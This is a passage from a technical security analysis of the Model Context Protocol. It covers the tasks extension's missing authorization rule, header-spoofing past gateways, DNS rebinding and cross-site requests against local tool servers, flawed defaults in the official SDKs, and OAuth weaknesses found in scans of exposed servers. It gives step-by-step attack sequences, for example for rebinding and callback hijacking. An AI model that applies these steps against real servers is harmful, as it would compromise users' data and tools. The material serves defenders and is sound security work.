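A server can answer a slow tool call with a task ID, which the client uses to ask for the result later. The maintainers moved this feature into an extension and removed `tasks/list`, the request that listed existing tasks. Without sessions, many servers could not reliably decide which tasks belonged in a caller's list.

Removing the list closes one route to other people's task IDs, which attackers could use to exploit the task flaw in the Python SDK. According to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-52870*, attackers could also remove questions that the server had queued for other clients. Removing the list doesn't fix the underlying mistake, which was that the server didn't check who owned a task.

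*Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal for the extension, required servers to check on every task request that the client may access the task. The security company Mindgard found that the published extension omits this requirement but keeps the proposal's other three security rules unchanged (*Zero Auth != Zero Trust*, 2026). If a server follows only the published rules, someone who obtains another user's task ID could read the result, cancel the task or answer questions meant for that user. They could also subscribe to the task and receive the result when it was ready.

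The omission looks accidental. The maintainers' test suite mentions the missing rule but doesn't test it, because messages alone don't show whether a server checks permissions. The rule that task IDs must be hard to guess is untested for a similar reason, but the published text includes it.

Mindgard argues that the core specification doesn't fill the gap, because its authorization rules concern whether a token was issued for the right server. This reading is debatable, since the same rules tell servers to ensure that "no data is returned to unauthorized parties". Still, a developer who follows the extension's own instructions could miss the check. An attacker also needs a task ID, so the gap matters most where IDs leak or are easy to guess. Mindgard says in *The MUST that Never Made it into MCP's New Tasks Extension* (2026) that it reported the gap to the maintainers on 30 July.

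### Headers that repeat the message

The `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers repeat information from the message body, so a gateway between clients and servers can route requests or enforce rules without parsing the JSON. A server can also mark individual tool arguments for the client to copy into headers.

The copies of the same information in a request's header and body can differ. Suppose a company's gateway lets contractors use only the `search` tool and reads the tool's name from the header. A contractor sends a request with `search` in the header and `delete_records` in the body. The gateway approves the request, and a server that reads only the body deletes the records.

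To prevent this, Model Context Protocol requires servers to compare the headers with the body and reject any mismatch with status code 400 and a `HeaderMismatch` error. This requirement applies only to the new revision, so a contractor could label the request with an older version, and a server that still supports that version might not compare the headers with the body. Gateways that rely on the headers should therefore reject requests that specify an older version or no version.

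Encoding can also let a forbidden tool name past a gateway. A client must encode a tool name in Base64 if it contains characters that headers can't carry, and the server decodes it before making the comparison. A gateway that blocks `delete_records` by matching that exact text could miss an encoded version, and the server would then find no mismatch. The specification requires gateways that inspect these values to decode them. Listing permitted tools is safer than listing forbidden ones, because the gateway would refuse any name that isn't explicitly permitted.

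### Akamai's criticism

The internet security company Akamai published an analysis of the release candidate on 25 June, according to SiliconANGLE's *New MCP specification kills old risks but opens fresh attack surfaces* (2026). Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, in *The New MCP Specification*, credit the revision with removing session hijacking and unprompted questions from servers. Their objection is that developers now have to build protections themselves. They warn about guessable identifiers, altered state and mismatched headers, and add several other risks:

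- A server might trust a claim in `_meta`, such as one that the sender is an administrator, although the client can write anything there.
- A developer might mark a password or API key for copying into a header, where proxies and logging systems can read it.
- An attacker might store a malicious script through a tool that displays interactive panels. The panel's sandbox limits the damage, but the script could still show a fake login form or steal data visible in the panel.
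- An attacker might start many expensive background tasks and disconnect, leaving the server to do the work.

These are realistic mistakes, but the claim that responsibility has moved from the protocol to developers is only partly right. Developers already had to check who owned a session, and several official SDKs failed to do so. The specification also has mandatory rules on altered state and mismatched headers, two of Akamai's main concerns. Akamai acknowledges the warning about state but objects that the specification doesn't prescribe a specific way to protect it.

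The maintainers don't respond to Akamai in their July release announcement, but Körbächer's guide, which the Agentic AI Foundation published in August, provides much of the practical advice on protecting state that Akamai found lacking. Descope is less worried about the revision and writes that it changes "basically nothing" about login for servers that already followed the authorization rules.

### Servers that still accept older revisions

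A server that supports only the new revision should ignore session IDs and refuse the old GET and DELETE requests. Many servers will support both revisions for some time because older clients can't connect otherwise, so the official SDKs that support several revisions keep the old session code.

On a server that supports both old and new revisions, the risk of session hijacking depends on which one the victim's client uses. Clients on the new revision have no session to hijack, but those that still perform the handshake may have one, so the server still needs random session IDs and a check that each belongs to the sender. Upgrading every legitimate client doesn't remove the risk to gateway rules, because an attacker can still choose an older revision.

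The 12-month transition period covers features that the new MCP revision still contains but discourages, including the HTTP+SSE transport. SecurityWeek (2026) describes it as a window for "legacy versions", which can be misleading. Alexander's proposal removed sessions from Streamable HTTP without a transition period and left servers that needed them on the older revision. A server that still offers HTTP+SSE may still put session IDs in its URLs, whatever it does on its newer address.

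The available figures don't show how many servers have migrated. Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP* reports that cloud providers and tool vendors announced support within days. The TypeScript, Python, Go and C# SDKs supported the revision on the day of its release. On the same day, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counted more than 950 servers in Claude's directory but didn't report how many used the new revision. Support in Claude's own products was still to come.

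Alexander's survey suggests that most developers will have little code to change. But a server can have sessions even if its developer wrote no code for them, because the SDK may create them. Operators therefore need to check which MCP revisions their SDK accepts, and can turn off the older ones once they confirm from their logs that no client uses them.

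## How web pages reach tool servers on the user's own machine

A hostile web page can reach a tool server even when the server is bound to 127.0.0.1, because the user's browser runs on the same machine and can send the page's requests to the loopback port. CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes attackers using a victim's browser as a proxy into private networks.

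In this attack, the script calls the tool server directly, without going through the AI agent, so the attacker doesn't have to trick a model and the host never shows the user an approval prompt.

### What the same-origin policy permits

A page's origin is the scheme, hostname and port it was loaded from. `http://127.0.0.1:8000` and `http://127.0.0.1:9000` are different origins because their ports differ. Under the same-origin policy, a browser lets a script read responses only from the script's own origin. A server can make exceptions with response headers such as `Access-Control-Allow-Origin`, which names the origins that may read a response.

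The same-origin policy restricts reading responses from other sites more than it restricts sending requests to them. Pages have always been able to load images from other sites and submit forms to them, and the browser sends these requests without first checking whether the other site allows them.

### Plain cross-site requests

Suppose a page at `https://attacker.example` sends a `tools/call` message to `http://127.0.0.1:8000/mcp`. If the server runs the tool, the browser withholds the result from the page's script, but the tool may already have deleted a file or sent a message. This attack is cross-site request forgery, which abuses the user's browser rather than a server's position in a network.

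The message format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives some protection. When a script tries to send another origin a request that an ordinary web form couldn't produce, the browser first sends a preflight, a short request for the server's permission. An MCP message normally triggers a preflight because its content type is JSON, and the `Mcp-Method` header that MCP now requires also triggers one. If the server doesn't grant permission, the browser never sends the tool call.

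A server loses this protection if it accepts JSON labelled as plain text without the extra headers. Web forms can send plain text, so a script can send such a request too. Some servers don't check the content type, and the specification lets a server that supports very old clients assume the March 2025 revision when the version header is missing. If such a server issues session IDs, the script can't read its ID and so can't include it in the next request, but a server without sessions may run the tool immediately.

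The Rust program dynoxide had this kind of gap until version 0.9.13, according to Positive Technologies' *Pypi · Dynoxide · CVE-2026-42559*. A server can close it by refusing any request that names an unfamiliar website as its origin.

### DNS rebinding, from page load to tool call

DNS rebinding also lets the attacker read the responses. The technique is much older than MCP. *State of DNS Rebinding in 2023* (Meyer, 2023) traces it to 1996 for Java applets and 2002 for JavaScript. Attackers can also use it to get past a server's check on the URLs it fetches, but here they use it to make the browser treat the local server as part of the attacker's site.

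Van Ieperen (2026), in *Local Network Access Standard*, a master's thesis at Radboud University, sets out the general method. Against a tool server without a login on port 8000, it would work like this:

1. The user opens a page at `http://attacker.example:8000`. The attacker's DNS server gives the browser a public address and tells it to keep that address for only a very short time.
2. The browser loads the page from the attacker's web server and runs its script.
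3. The script waits until the browser has discarded the address, then sends a request to the same hostname and port.
4. The browser looks up the name again. This time the DNS server answers 127.0.0.1.
5. The browser connects to the tool server. The scheme, hostname and port haven't changed, so the browser treats the tool server as part of the attacker's site.
6. The script sends `tools/list` and reads the names and arguments of the tools.
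7. The script sends a `tools/call`, reads the result and forwards it to another machine that the attacker controls.

The browser considers the requests in steps 6 and 7 same-origin, so it doesn't send a preflight, and the script can add every header that MCP requires. Session IDs don't prevent the attack either, because on a server that uses an older revision, the script can perform the handshake and read its own session ID from the response.

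HTTPS would stop the attack at step 5, because the tool server has no certificate for `attacker.example`. Servers on loopback normally use plain HTTP.

What the attacker can do depends on the server's tools. GCVE's *GHSA-8JXR-PR72-R468* (2026), the advisory for the official Java library, compares the attacker to a locally running AI agent, which can make any tool call. If the server can write files or run shell commands, the attacker may be able to take over the user's account on the machine.

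Van Ieperen cites Tavis Ormandy's 2017 finding that a web page could use rebinding to change the settings of the file-sharing program Transmission. One setting specified a command to run when a download finished, so the page could run arbitrary commands. The thesis also cites MCP Inspector, a debugging tool for MCP servers, in which rebinding led to remote code execution.

The attack can also reach a tool server on another machine, such as one that a company runs for its staff, if the DNS server answers with that machine's private address in step 4. The company's firewall doesn't stop the request, because it comes from an employee's browser inside the network.

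### What the Origin and Host headers contain

The tool server can recognise these requests by their `Origin` and `Host` headers. `Host` contains the hostname and port from the requested URL. The browser sets both headers, and scripts can't change them.

| Sender | `Origin` | `Host` |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own desktop client | Usually absent | `127.0.0.1:8000` |
| Script sending a plain cross-site POST | `https://attacker.example` | `127.0.0.1:8000` |
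| Script sending a POST after rebinding | `http://attacker.example:8000` | `attacker.example:8000` |
| Script sending a GET after rebinding | Usually absent | `attacker.example:8000` |

MCP requires servers to check the `Origin` header and respond with status code 403 if it is present and invalid. A server can't require every request to include the header, because desktop clients aren't browsers and often don't send it. The server also has to make the check before it runs the tool.

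Servers need to check both the `Origin` and `Host` headers. An `Origin` check covers both kinds of POST in the table, but it can miss a GET after rebinding, because browsers usually omit `Origin` when a page requests something from its own site. This matters for servers that support older revisions, in which a GET request opens an event stream. A `Host` check catches that request, since the header still contains the attacker's domain. But a `Host` check alone doesn't stop a plain cross-site request, whose `Host` header is the same as that of the user's own client.

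The server should compare the `Origin` and `Host` headers each with a fixed list of permitted values. Checking only that they match each other isn't enough, because they also match after rebinding. Comparing only part of the name is unsafe, as it is with allowlists for outgoing requests. Van Ieperen describes an ASUS driver-management program that accepted any domain containing the text `driverhub.asus.com`.

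### The same omission in six official libraries

The first MCP revision, in November 2024, required the `Origin` check. But between December 2025 and July 2026, the maintainers of six of the ten official SDKs published advisories saying their HTTP servers had no protection against DNS rebinding or left it off by default.

The first two advisories appeared on 2 December 2025. OSV's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025) covers the TypeScript SDK and NVD's *CVE-2025-66416* covers the Python SDK. Both SDKs already contained the protection, but it was off by default. NVD's *CVE-2026-34742* reports the same default in the Go SDK.

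According to GCVE, the Java SDK didn't check `Origin`. NVD's *CVE-2026-42559* (2026) describes a missing `Host` check in the Rust SDK. The Ruby SDK checked neither header, and DevGuard's *GHSA-rjr6-rcgv-9m7m* (2026) dates the disclosure of the Ruby flaw to 30 July, two days after the latest MCP revision.

| SDK | Advisory | Affected versions | Default in those versions | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
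| TypeScript | CVE-2025-66414 | Before 1.24.0 | Protection off | 1.24.0 |
| Python | CVE-2025-66416 | Before 1.23.0 | Protection off | 1.23.0 |
| Go | CVE-2026-34742 | Before 1.4.0 | Protection off | 1.4.0, which turns it on for servers bound to localhost |
| Java | CVE-2026-35568 | Before 1.0.0 | No `Origin` check | 1.0.0 |
| Rust | CVE-2026-42559 | Before 1.4.0 | No `Host` check | 1.4.0, which accepts only loopback names by default |
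| Ruby | GHSA-rjr6-rcgv-9m7m | Before 0.23.0 | Neither check | 0.23.0 |

A developer who relied on one of these SDKs to follow the specification therefore built a non-compliant server. The repeated omission suggests that making a rule mandatory isn't enough if nobody tests the libraries against it.

Updating the SDK doesn't protect every server. Kodem's *CVE-2026-34742* explains that the Go SDK enables the protection automatically only when the server binds to localhost. A server that binds to 0.0.0.0 is just as easy to reach from the user's browser, so its developer has to configure the protection by hand.

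The Rust fix is the best documented. According to the project's advisory, reproduced in vuln.today's *CVE-2026-42559* (2026), version 1.4.0 accepts requests only if the `Host` header contains `localhost`, `127.0.0.1` or `::1`, and answers others with a 403. Developers who run the server under a public name have to add that name to the allowed list. Developers can also turn the check off, but the project advises against this unless a proxy in front of the server validates `Host`. People who can't update can also use such a proxy.

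Version 1.4.0 doesn't check `Origin`. The project treats adding that check as a separate improvement and argues that rebinding can't get past the `Host` check, because a browser can't forge the header. That is right about rebinding, but the fix relies on the preflight rules to stop ordinary cross-site requests and doesn't meet the specification's requirement to check `Origin`.

### A fix that left both lists open

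NVD's *CVE-2026-11624* (2026) describes the same kind of flaw but doesn't name the product. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-49089* (2026) identifies the product as MCP Toolbox for Databases, the Google server that also had the redirect flaw, and credits Jonathan Leitschuh with the report.

Before version 0.25.0, operators could list permitted origins with `--allowed-origins` but could not list permitted hosts. Version 0.25.0 added `--allowed-hosts` for this. Both options default to `*`, which permits everything, and the server prints a warning at startup if either still has that value.

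An operator who installs the update and changes nothing else is therefore as exposed as before. CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-11624* advises people to install the update and set both lists themselves. A scanner that checks only version numbers would count an updated but unconfigured server as fixed.

Google chose the open default so that existing installations would keep working. The concern is reasonable, since a strict list would lock out users who reach the server under a name its operator forgot to add. But people rarely read the startup warning when a script or another program launches the server. The Rust SDK's default is safer because a developer soon notices if it blocks legitimate requests, whereas an open list causes no visible problem until someone exploits it.

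Google rated the flaw 9.4, while the TypeScript, Python and Go flaws were each rated 7.6 on the same scale. The scores differ more because of the raters' assumptions than because of the attacks. Google assumed that the attack needs no special conditions and could also harm systems connected to the server, such as a database. The raters of the other three flaws assumed that the attack needs certain conditions, and they counted no harm beyond the server.

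The toolbox had another browser-related flaw, which put only users of the 2024 HTTP+SSE transport at risk. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-9739* (2026), Google's developers added the two lists but accidentally left a fixed `Access-Control-Allow-Origin: *` header in the code that opens the event stream. GitLab calls this a DNS rebinding flaw, but the header lets scripts on any site read the stream, so an attacker may not have needed rebinding. The stream also tells the client where to post its messages.

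### What the attack requires

All of the following have to be true for a hostile page to read results from a local tool server:

- The server uses HTTP. The TypeScript, Python and Rust advisories state that stdio servers aren't affected.
- The server answers requests without authentication.
- The server is running while the page is open.
- The user opens the hostile page, or a page that displays it in a frame, and keeps it open until the second DNS look-up.
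- The attacker knows or guesses the port. Many servers use the default in their documentation, and a script can try several.
- The server doesn't check `Host` or `Origin` properly.
- The browser doesn't block the request.

NVD's statement that an attacker could send "authenticated requests" through the Rust flaw seems to contradict the second condition, but the hostile page doesn't have the access token that the user's client holds. The browser doesn't send the user's localhost cookies either, because it stores cookies by hostname and the hostname in the request is `attacker.example`. A server that requires a valid token on each request should therefore refuse the script's requests, even if it checks neither header.

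The conditions rule out most computer users, but a developer who tests an HTTP server on a laptop can easily meet the first three. A single page can try the attack on every visitor, so the attacker doesn't need to find that developer in advance. The advisories describe what such a page could do but don't report attacks on real users.

### How browsers now restrict local requests

Since late 2025, several browsers have asked users for permission before a website may contact their local network. The rules come from *Local Network Access*, a draft from WICG, a group in which browser makers develop new web features. The draft divides addresses into public, local and loopback. A page from a public address needs the user's permission to contact a local or loopback address. Only pages loaded securely, normally over HTTPS, can get this permission.

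The browser checks the address it has connected to, not the hostname, and repeats the check for every new connection. In the rebinding example, it records that the page at `attacker.example` came from a public address. When the name later resolves to 127.0.0.1, the browser detects a request from a public page to loopback.

The user normally doesn't see a prompt in that case. The tool server uses plain HTTP, so the attacker's page must too, or the two wouldn't share an origin. Chrome silently rejects local requests from insecure pages, according to *Intent to Ship*, the Chrome developers' announcement of the feature (Thompson, 2025). Van Ieperen concludes that the new permission effectively stops traditional DNS rebinding.

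A plain cross-site request from an HTTPS page triggers a permission prompt in Chrome. University of Illinois' *Google Chrome Local Network Access Permission* gives the wording as "Look for and connect to any device on your local network." If the user agrees, the browser sends the request, and whether the tool runs depends on the server's own checks. The same-origin policy still applies to the response.

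The draft originally had a single permission, but MDN's *Local network access* now describes separate permissions for loopback and for the rest of the local network, so users can let a site find a printer without also letting it contact programs on their own machine.

Not every browser has these restrictions yet:

| Browser | Restrictions on ordinary web requests |
|---|---|
| Chrome | Since version 142, October 2025 |
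| Edge | Since version 143 |
| Firefox on desktop | Since version 149 with strict tracking protection; for other users in stages from version 151 |
| Firefox on Android | Planned in July 2026 |
| Safari | Enforcement code still in development in July 2026 |

Thompson first announced the change for Chrome 141, then delayed it to Chrome 142 because of a bug that could break Wi-Fi login pages on Android. Esri's *What to know about new permission prompt for Google Chrome 142* (2025) gives the version for Edge. Mozilla's *Control personal device and local network permissions in Firefox* explains that the change started earlier for users with strict tracking protection, and Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) describes a gradual release in versions 151 to 153.

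WebKit (2026), the project behind Safari's browser engine, added part of its enforcement code on 23 July, citing DNS rebinding as the reason to check the connected address. Because this evidence comes from a development record, developers shouldn't assume that Safari users have the protection.

Chrome 147 and Firefox 154 extended the prompts to WebSockets, a type of long-lived connection, according to Visualware (2026) and Linuxiac's *Firefox 154 Adds WebSocket Local Network Protection and New AI Controls*. This makes little difference to standard MCP servers, because their networked transports use ordinary HTTP.

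### What still gets through

The largest known gap is that Chrome doesn't apply the restrictions when the browser navigates a whole window to a local address, though it does when a page loads something in the background or in a frame. Users need this exception to open their router's settings page. Van Ieperen cites a report from early 2026 of a rebinding attack that uses the exception by opening a new window. He notes that users are more likely to notice such an attack, but didn't test it in the thesis. The WICG draft still lists main-window navigation as not covered in Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome and Edge.

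A page can also come from the local network. According to the draft, Chromium restricts requests from public pages but not yet those from pages at local addresses. A café's Wi-Fi login page may come from such an address, and a malicious login page could scan the customer's laptop for vulnerable servers.

Chromium also treats a public website as local if the browser loads it through a proxy on a local address. Under the draft's rules, a proxy on the user's own machine would make every site look like a loopback page, which needs no permission. Developers often run such proxies to inspect traffic, so the people most likely to have a local tool server may also be among the less protected.

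Android apps that display web pages through the system's WebView component don't show the prompt either. Thompson explains that WebView grants the permission automatically because it can't yet request new kinds of permission.

Van Ieperen found another way around the permission in Chrome 144. A page can start an encrypted connection to a local program and hide a short message in the hostname it requests. The connection fails before the browser asks the user for permission. This lets a website pass an identifier to an app that cooperates with it, which is a serious privacy problem. But the page can't call a tool this way, because the tool server never receives a valid HTTP request.

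The prompt also relies on the user's judgement. Van Ieperen crawled 45,000 popular websites and found 73 attempts to contact local addresses. Most came from scripts that detect bots, code developers left in by mistake, or sites that communicate with their own desktop programs. Users who see prompts for such reasons may start clicking "Allow" out of habit. They also can't tell from the prompt's wording that a site might be able to run an AI agent's tools.

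Some employers turn the prompt off with a Chrome policy that grants the permission to every website, which restores the behaviour from before version 142. On those computers, only its own header checks and authentication protect an HTTP tool server.

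## Authentication on exposed servers: what is required and what is deployed

A networked server has to establish who sent each request and what that sender may do, because it can't rely on the operating system to verify its callers as a stdio server can. MCP has detailed rules for this, but they are optional, and many operators of servers on the public internet don't apply them.

Operators mostly choose between static keys and OAuth. A static key is a secret string that the operator gives to a user, whose client sends it with every request. Static keys work well for one person or a small team, but a leaked key stays valid until somebody replaces it. OAuth takes more effort to set up, but it gives each user a login page, a chance to refuse access and a token that expires. Zhou and colleagues point out that static keys offer no standard way for users to log in, give consent and link their accounts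 across different clients.

### What a server checks in a token

After the login, the client sends an access token in the `Authorization` header of every request. Many login services issue tokens as signed JSON. Decoded, one might contain:

```json
{"iss": "https://login.example.com",
 "aud": "https://mcp.example.com/mcp",
 "sub": "user-42",
 "exp": 1796472000,
 "scope": "files:read"}
```

The `sub` field identifies the user, and `exp` is a time in seconds since 1970, in this case noon UTC on 5 December 2026. The server first verifies the signature with the login service's public key, because otherwise anyone could write these fields. It then makes four checks:

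| Check | What the server compares the field with | What could happen without the check |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer (`iss`) | A fixed list of login services the operator trusts | An attacker runs their own login service and signs their own tokens |
| Audience (`aud`) | The server's own address | A token for a different server works on this one |
| Expiry (`exp`) | The current time | A leaked token works indefinitely |
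| Scope (`scope`) | The permission that the requested tool needs | A token for reading files also deletes them |

Some login services instead issue tokens that are random strings. The server then has to request a token's details from the login service and apply the same checks to them.

Developers can overlook the audience check because the server seems to work without it. Suppose a company's notes server and payroll server use the same login service. Alice connects her agent to the notes server, and an attacker who has taken over that server copies her token. When the attacker presents the token to the payroll server, its signature, issuer and expiry are valid. Only the audience shows that the token was meant for the notes server. For this check to be possible, the client has to name the server in a `resource` parameter when it starts the login and again when it collects the token.

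Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires servers to answer an invalid or expired token with status code 401. If the token is valid but lacks a permission, the server should answer with 403 and name the scopes the request needs. The client can then ask the user for them, so an agent can start with read access and request more only when a tool needs it. The protocol doesn't define which scope belongs to which tool, so the developer has to decide that and check the scope on every call, and can't use a session ID in place of any of these checks.

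### Why a server may not pass a token on

Many tool servers are front ends to another service, such as the code-hosting site GitHub. The simplest design is to forward the client's token to that service, but MCP forbids this practice, known as token passthrough. Servers may accept only tokens issued for them and must not "accept or transit any other tokens".

The ban on forwarding tokens follows from the audience check, which requires each service to refuse tokens issued for another. Whether the login service issued the token for the tool server or for GitHub, the other should refuse it. Forwarding therefore works only if one of the two skips the check, and an attacker can then use a token stolen from one service at the other.

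Forwarding tokens also weakens the operator's control, because a client that holds a GitHub token can contact GitHub directly and avoid any limits or logging on the tool server. Someone who has stolen such a token can send it through the tool server, so that GitHub's logs show the server's address instead of the thief's.

The tool server should instead log in to the other service as a client in its own right and not share the second token. Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested closely, 81 had such a second login. The server must record which client each second login belongs to, and 40 of the 81 wrote this information into a value that passes through the user's browser. Seven servers accepted the value after the testers had changed it, so an attacker could have redirected the result of a victim's login to the attacker's website. Accepting a changed value is the same mistake as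 leaving `requestState` unprotected. A server can avoid it by storing the information itself and sending only a random reference through the browser.

### How the rules tightened

The first MCP revision had no authentication requirements for networked servers. Later revisions added rules step by step:

| Revision | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | None required |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 with PKCE; Dynamic Client Registration recommended |
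| June 2025 | Servers publish which login services they use and check the audience; clients name the server when they request a token |
| November 2025 | Client ID Metadata Documents preferred to Dynamic Client Registration |
| July 2026 | Dynamic Client Registration deprecated; clients check which login service answered and keep each service's credentials separate |

PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) protects the last part of the login. When the user approves access, the login service sends a short-lived code through the browser, and the client exchanges that code for a token. With PKCE, the client generates a secret at the start and sends only a hash of it. It reveals the secret when it exchanges the code, so someone who intercepts only the code can't use it.

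The July 2026 revision deals with clients that use several login services, where a malicious service could trick the client into sending one service's code to another. Login services should now include their own name in the response, and the client must stop if the name isn't the one it expected. If a service leaves the name out, the client usually carries on, but the maintainers expect to make the name mandatory in a later revision. Model Context Protocol (2026) also requires clients to register again when a server changes its login service, instead of reusing the old credentials.

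None of these revisions made authorization compulsory. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), from the November revision, marks it as optional, and so does the current text. Even a networked server that has a login only "should" follow the OAuth rules, so static keys are also allowed. Zhou and colleagues' description of OAuth 2.1 as mandatory since March 2025 applies only to servers whose developers chose to add authorization.

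Authentication could reasonably stay optional, since a server that offers a public timetable doesn't need to restrict access. But developers can also leave a private server open by accident. Padilla blames the defaults, because MCP's designers had stdio in mind and the quickest way to set up an HTTP server produces one without a login. Padilla compares this to Elasticsearch and Redis, databases that once accepted unauthenticated network connections by default, and recommends that the official development kits turn OAuth on unless the developer turns it off. That would prevent most accidents without banning public servers. The kits long failed to enforce the mandatory `Origin` check, which also suggests that a safe default would achieve more than another rule.

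### How many servers have a login

Zhou and colleagues conducted the largest study of authentication on MCP servers. They searched FOFA and Shodan for text typical of MCP, such as the names of its headers and methods, which gave 28,715 candidate addresses, and found 7,973 live servers among them. Two researchers checked a random 100 of the live servers by hand and found that one was not an MCP server.

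| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

The researchers examined the contents of a random selection of the open servers. Most looked like tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One was a company's customer database. Its operator had meant it for internal use but hadn't added a login, so anyone could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses. The researchers reported the exposure, which received the identifier CVE-2025-61510.

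Zhou and colleagues don't give the size of this selection, so readers can't calculate from it how many of the 3,233 open servers hold real data. The share is evidently small, but even 1% would be about 32 servers.

The 40.55% may also be somewhat too high for networked servers in general. The researchers kept only servers that returned a valid MCP message, and a server that answers unauthenticated requests with a 401 and no MCP message might have failed that test. The search engines also miss many servers behind firewalls and content delivery networks.

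### Flaws in servers that use OAuth

Zhou and colleagues then tested how well servers with OAuth had implemented it. They needed servers on which a program could register itself as a client, and 1,118 of the 2,428 allowed this. They removed 387 duplicates, 32 servers that turned out to require no login, 573 they couldn't test and 7 that behaved abnormally, which left 119.

Every one of the 119 had at least one flaw. The researchers' software raised 379 alerts, and they confirmed 325 of them by hand. Their counts for the individual flaws add up to 335, a small discrepancy that they don't explain:

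| Flaw | Servers (of 119) |
|---|---|
| Anyone can register a client with a callback address on any website | 114 |
| The login works without PKCE or with a weak form of it | 81 |
| The consent page doesn't show where the code will go | 72 |
| The login service accepts a callback address the client never registered | 28 |
| The login service accepts the ID of an unregistered client | 12 |
| The server omits PKCE in its own login to another service | 12 |
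| The server accepts altered routing information | 7 |
| A code works more than once | 6 |
| Protection against forged login requests is missing or predictable | 3 |

The callback address is where the login service sends the code after the user approves. An attacker can exploit the most common flaw as follows:

1. The attacker registers a client whose callback address is on their own website.
2. They send the victim a link to the genuine login page, with that client's ID in it.
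3. The victim logs in and approves the access.
4. The login service sends the code to the attacker's website.
5. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can call the victim's tools.

PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the attacker started the login and knows the secret. The victim still has to follow the link and approve the request. A consent page that clearly shows the callback address gives them a chance to notice the attack, but 72 of the servers didn't show the address.

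The 100% figure covers a narrow group, because the researchers tested only servers with automatic registration, which are the most likely to have the most common flaw. Strict company access controls also kept them from testing 316 servers, which may well be better protected. Accepting callback addresses from unknown parties is also close to the purpose of open registration, since a web-based agent needs a callback address on the internet and the login service can't know all such agents in advance. The flaw is still dangerous, and seven of the nine CVE identifiers the researchers obtained were for it.

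Zhou and colleagues recommend that login services accept only listed callback addresses, always show the address to the user, and refuse logins without PKCE. They also recommend Client ID Metadata Documents, which make it harder for an attacker to pose as a well-known application. An attacker can still publish a document for their own application, so the consent page remains important. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, clients that still use dynamic registration must now state whether they are web or desktop applications. A login service can then refuse a website callback for a desktop application, but an attacker can register as a web application.

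### No OAuth does not mean no login

In a July 2026 audit, Padilla found that 380 of 414 servers (91.8%) had no OAuth. Padilla calls this the rate of "unauthenticated servers", which is wrong because a server without OAuth may still require a static key. In the only scan where Padilla counted servers that let anyone call their tools without a credential, 106 of 464 (23%) did.

On the servers for which Padilla filed advisories, the static keys were often empty or predictable. Padilla doesn't say how many servers this affected, so they can't be added to the 23%.

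The way Padilla selected the servers also inflates the 91.8%. Padilla's program collected addresses from eleven sources, including package registries, code repositories and internet scans, and sent each server a handshake without credentials. Servers that refused it were left out of the audit. But when a server uses OAuth, MCP requires clients to send their token with every request, so a strict server refuses such a handshake. The 34 servers with OAuth in the audit must have accepted at least the handshake without a token. The best-protected servers therefore had almost no chance of entering the sample, and the same applies to the 23%.

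Padilla ran four scans between 15 and 24 July and confirmed 640 different servers. Of the 464 that answered on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) no longer answered three days later. Padilla attributes this to short-lived test deployments and developers' laptops going offline. A server whose operator had added a login would also have stopped answering the handshake, so some of the 193 may have become safer. Only 9 of the 41 servers Padilla rated critical disappeared, which suggests that the most dangerous servers stay online longer, although the numbers are small.

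Padilla's 23% and Zhou and colleagues' 40.55% may differ partly because the two studies tested different things. Padilla counted servers that required no credential for a tool call. Zhou and colleagues describe a probe based on the handshake, which some servers may complete without a key even though they require one for tool calls. Of the networked servers that respond to unknown clients at all, probably between a quarter and two fifths let them use tools. The share among all networked servers is likely to be lower.

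### How many servers are exposed

*MCP Servers on the Internet*, from the internet-scanning company Censys, reports a much larger count of 12,520 MCP services at 8,758 IP addresses on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 services by 6 May. Censys had started looking for MCP only on 24 April, so most of the increase probably came from finding services that were already online.

| Scan | Date | Servers found | Result on authentication |
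|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 28 April 2026 | 12,520 | All answered the probe without a login |
| Censys | 6 May 2026 | More than 21,000 | No separate analysis |
| Zhou and colleagues | Published May 2026 | 7,973 | 40.55% had none |
| Padilla | 15–24 July 2026 | 640 | 106 of 464 in one scan required no credential |

The scans differ in what they count. Censys counts services, and one IP address had 177 of them. Zhou and colleagues counted each combination of IP address and port once. Padilla started from at most about 4,000 candidates and merged the results by web address. The figure of 640 is also a total over four scans, so it exceeds the number online on any one day.

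Censys's figure leaves out most of the internet's MCP servers that have a working login. Censys notes that its scanner couldn't have listed what the services it counted offer if they had implemented OAuth properly. Applying the 40.55% to the 21,000 would therefore give a wrong estimate of the number of open servers.

An open list of tools doesn't prove that a stranger can use them. Censys didn't call any of the tools it found, and warns that some servers may be dummies or may need a personal token to work. It found about 90 services with tools named `run_command`, `execute_command` or similar. It also found a server labelled as a company's production server that appeared to expose API keys, but concluded that it was probably a decoy for attackers.

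Padilla reports that the 640 servers have 687 unauthenticated tools that can run shell commands. Censys had earlier put the same number of services, 687 of 12,520, in its "system control" category. This may be a coincidence, but Padilla's number needs confirmation before it is used.

Smaller scans support the general picture. Knostic, a security company, found 1,862 exposed servers in an earlier search and checked 119 by hand. All 119 listed their tools without authentication. (These aren't the 119 that Zhou and colleagues tested.) Bitsight's *It's 2 AM* describes a search that found hundreds of open servers. Exposure of AI systems in general is growing too. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Censys detected AI services at 294,000 IP addresses in early 2026, up from 183,000 in October 2025, though many of these services are unrelated to MCP.

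Attackers can run the same searches. Santander Pelaez examined 14 days of logs from a small, unremarkable web host and found strangers looking for MCP servers and AI assistant credentials (*Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*, 2026). An operator therefore can't rely on an unpublished address to keep a server hidden.

All the large scans predate the revision of 28 July 2026, so they can't show whether it changed anything. Because the revision left authorization optional, there is little reason to expect fewer open servers.

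### Langflow: a login that let strangers in

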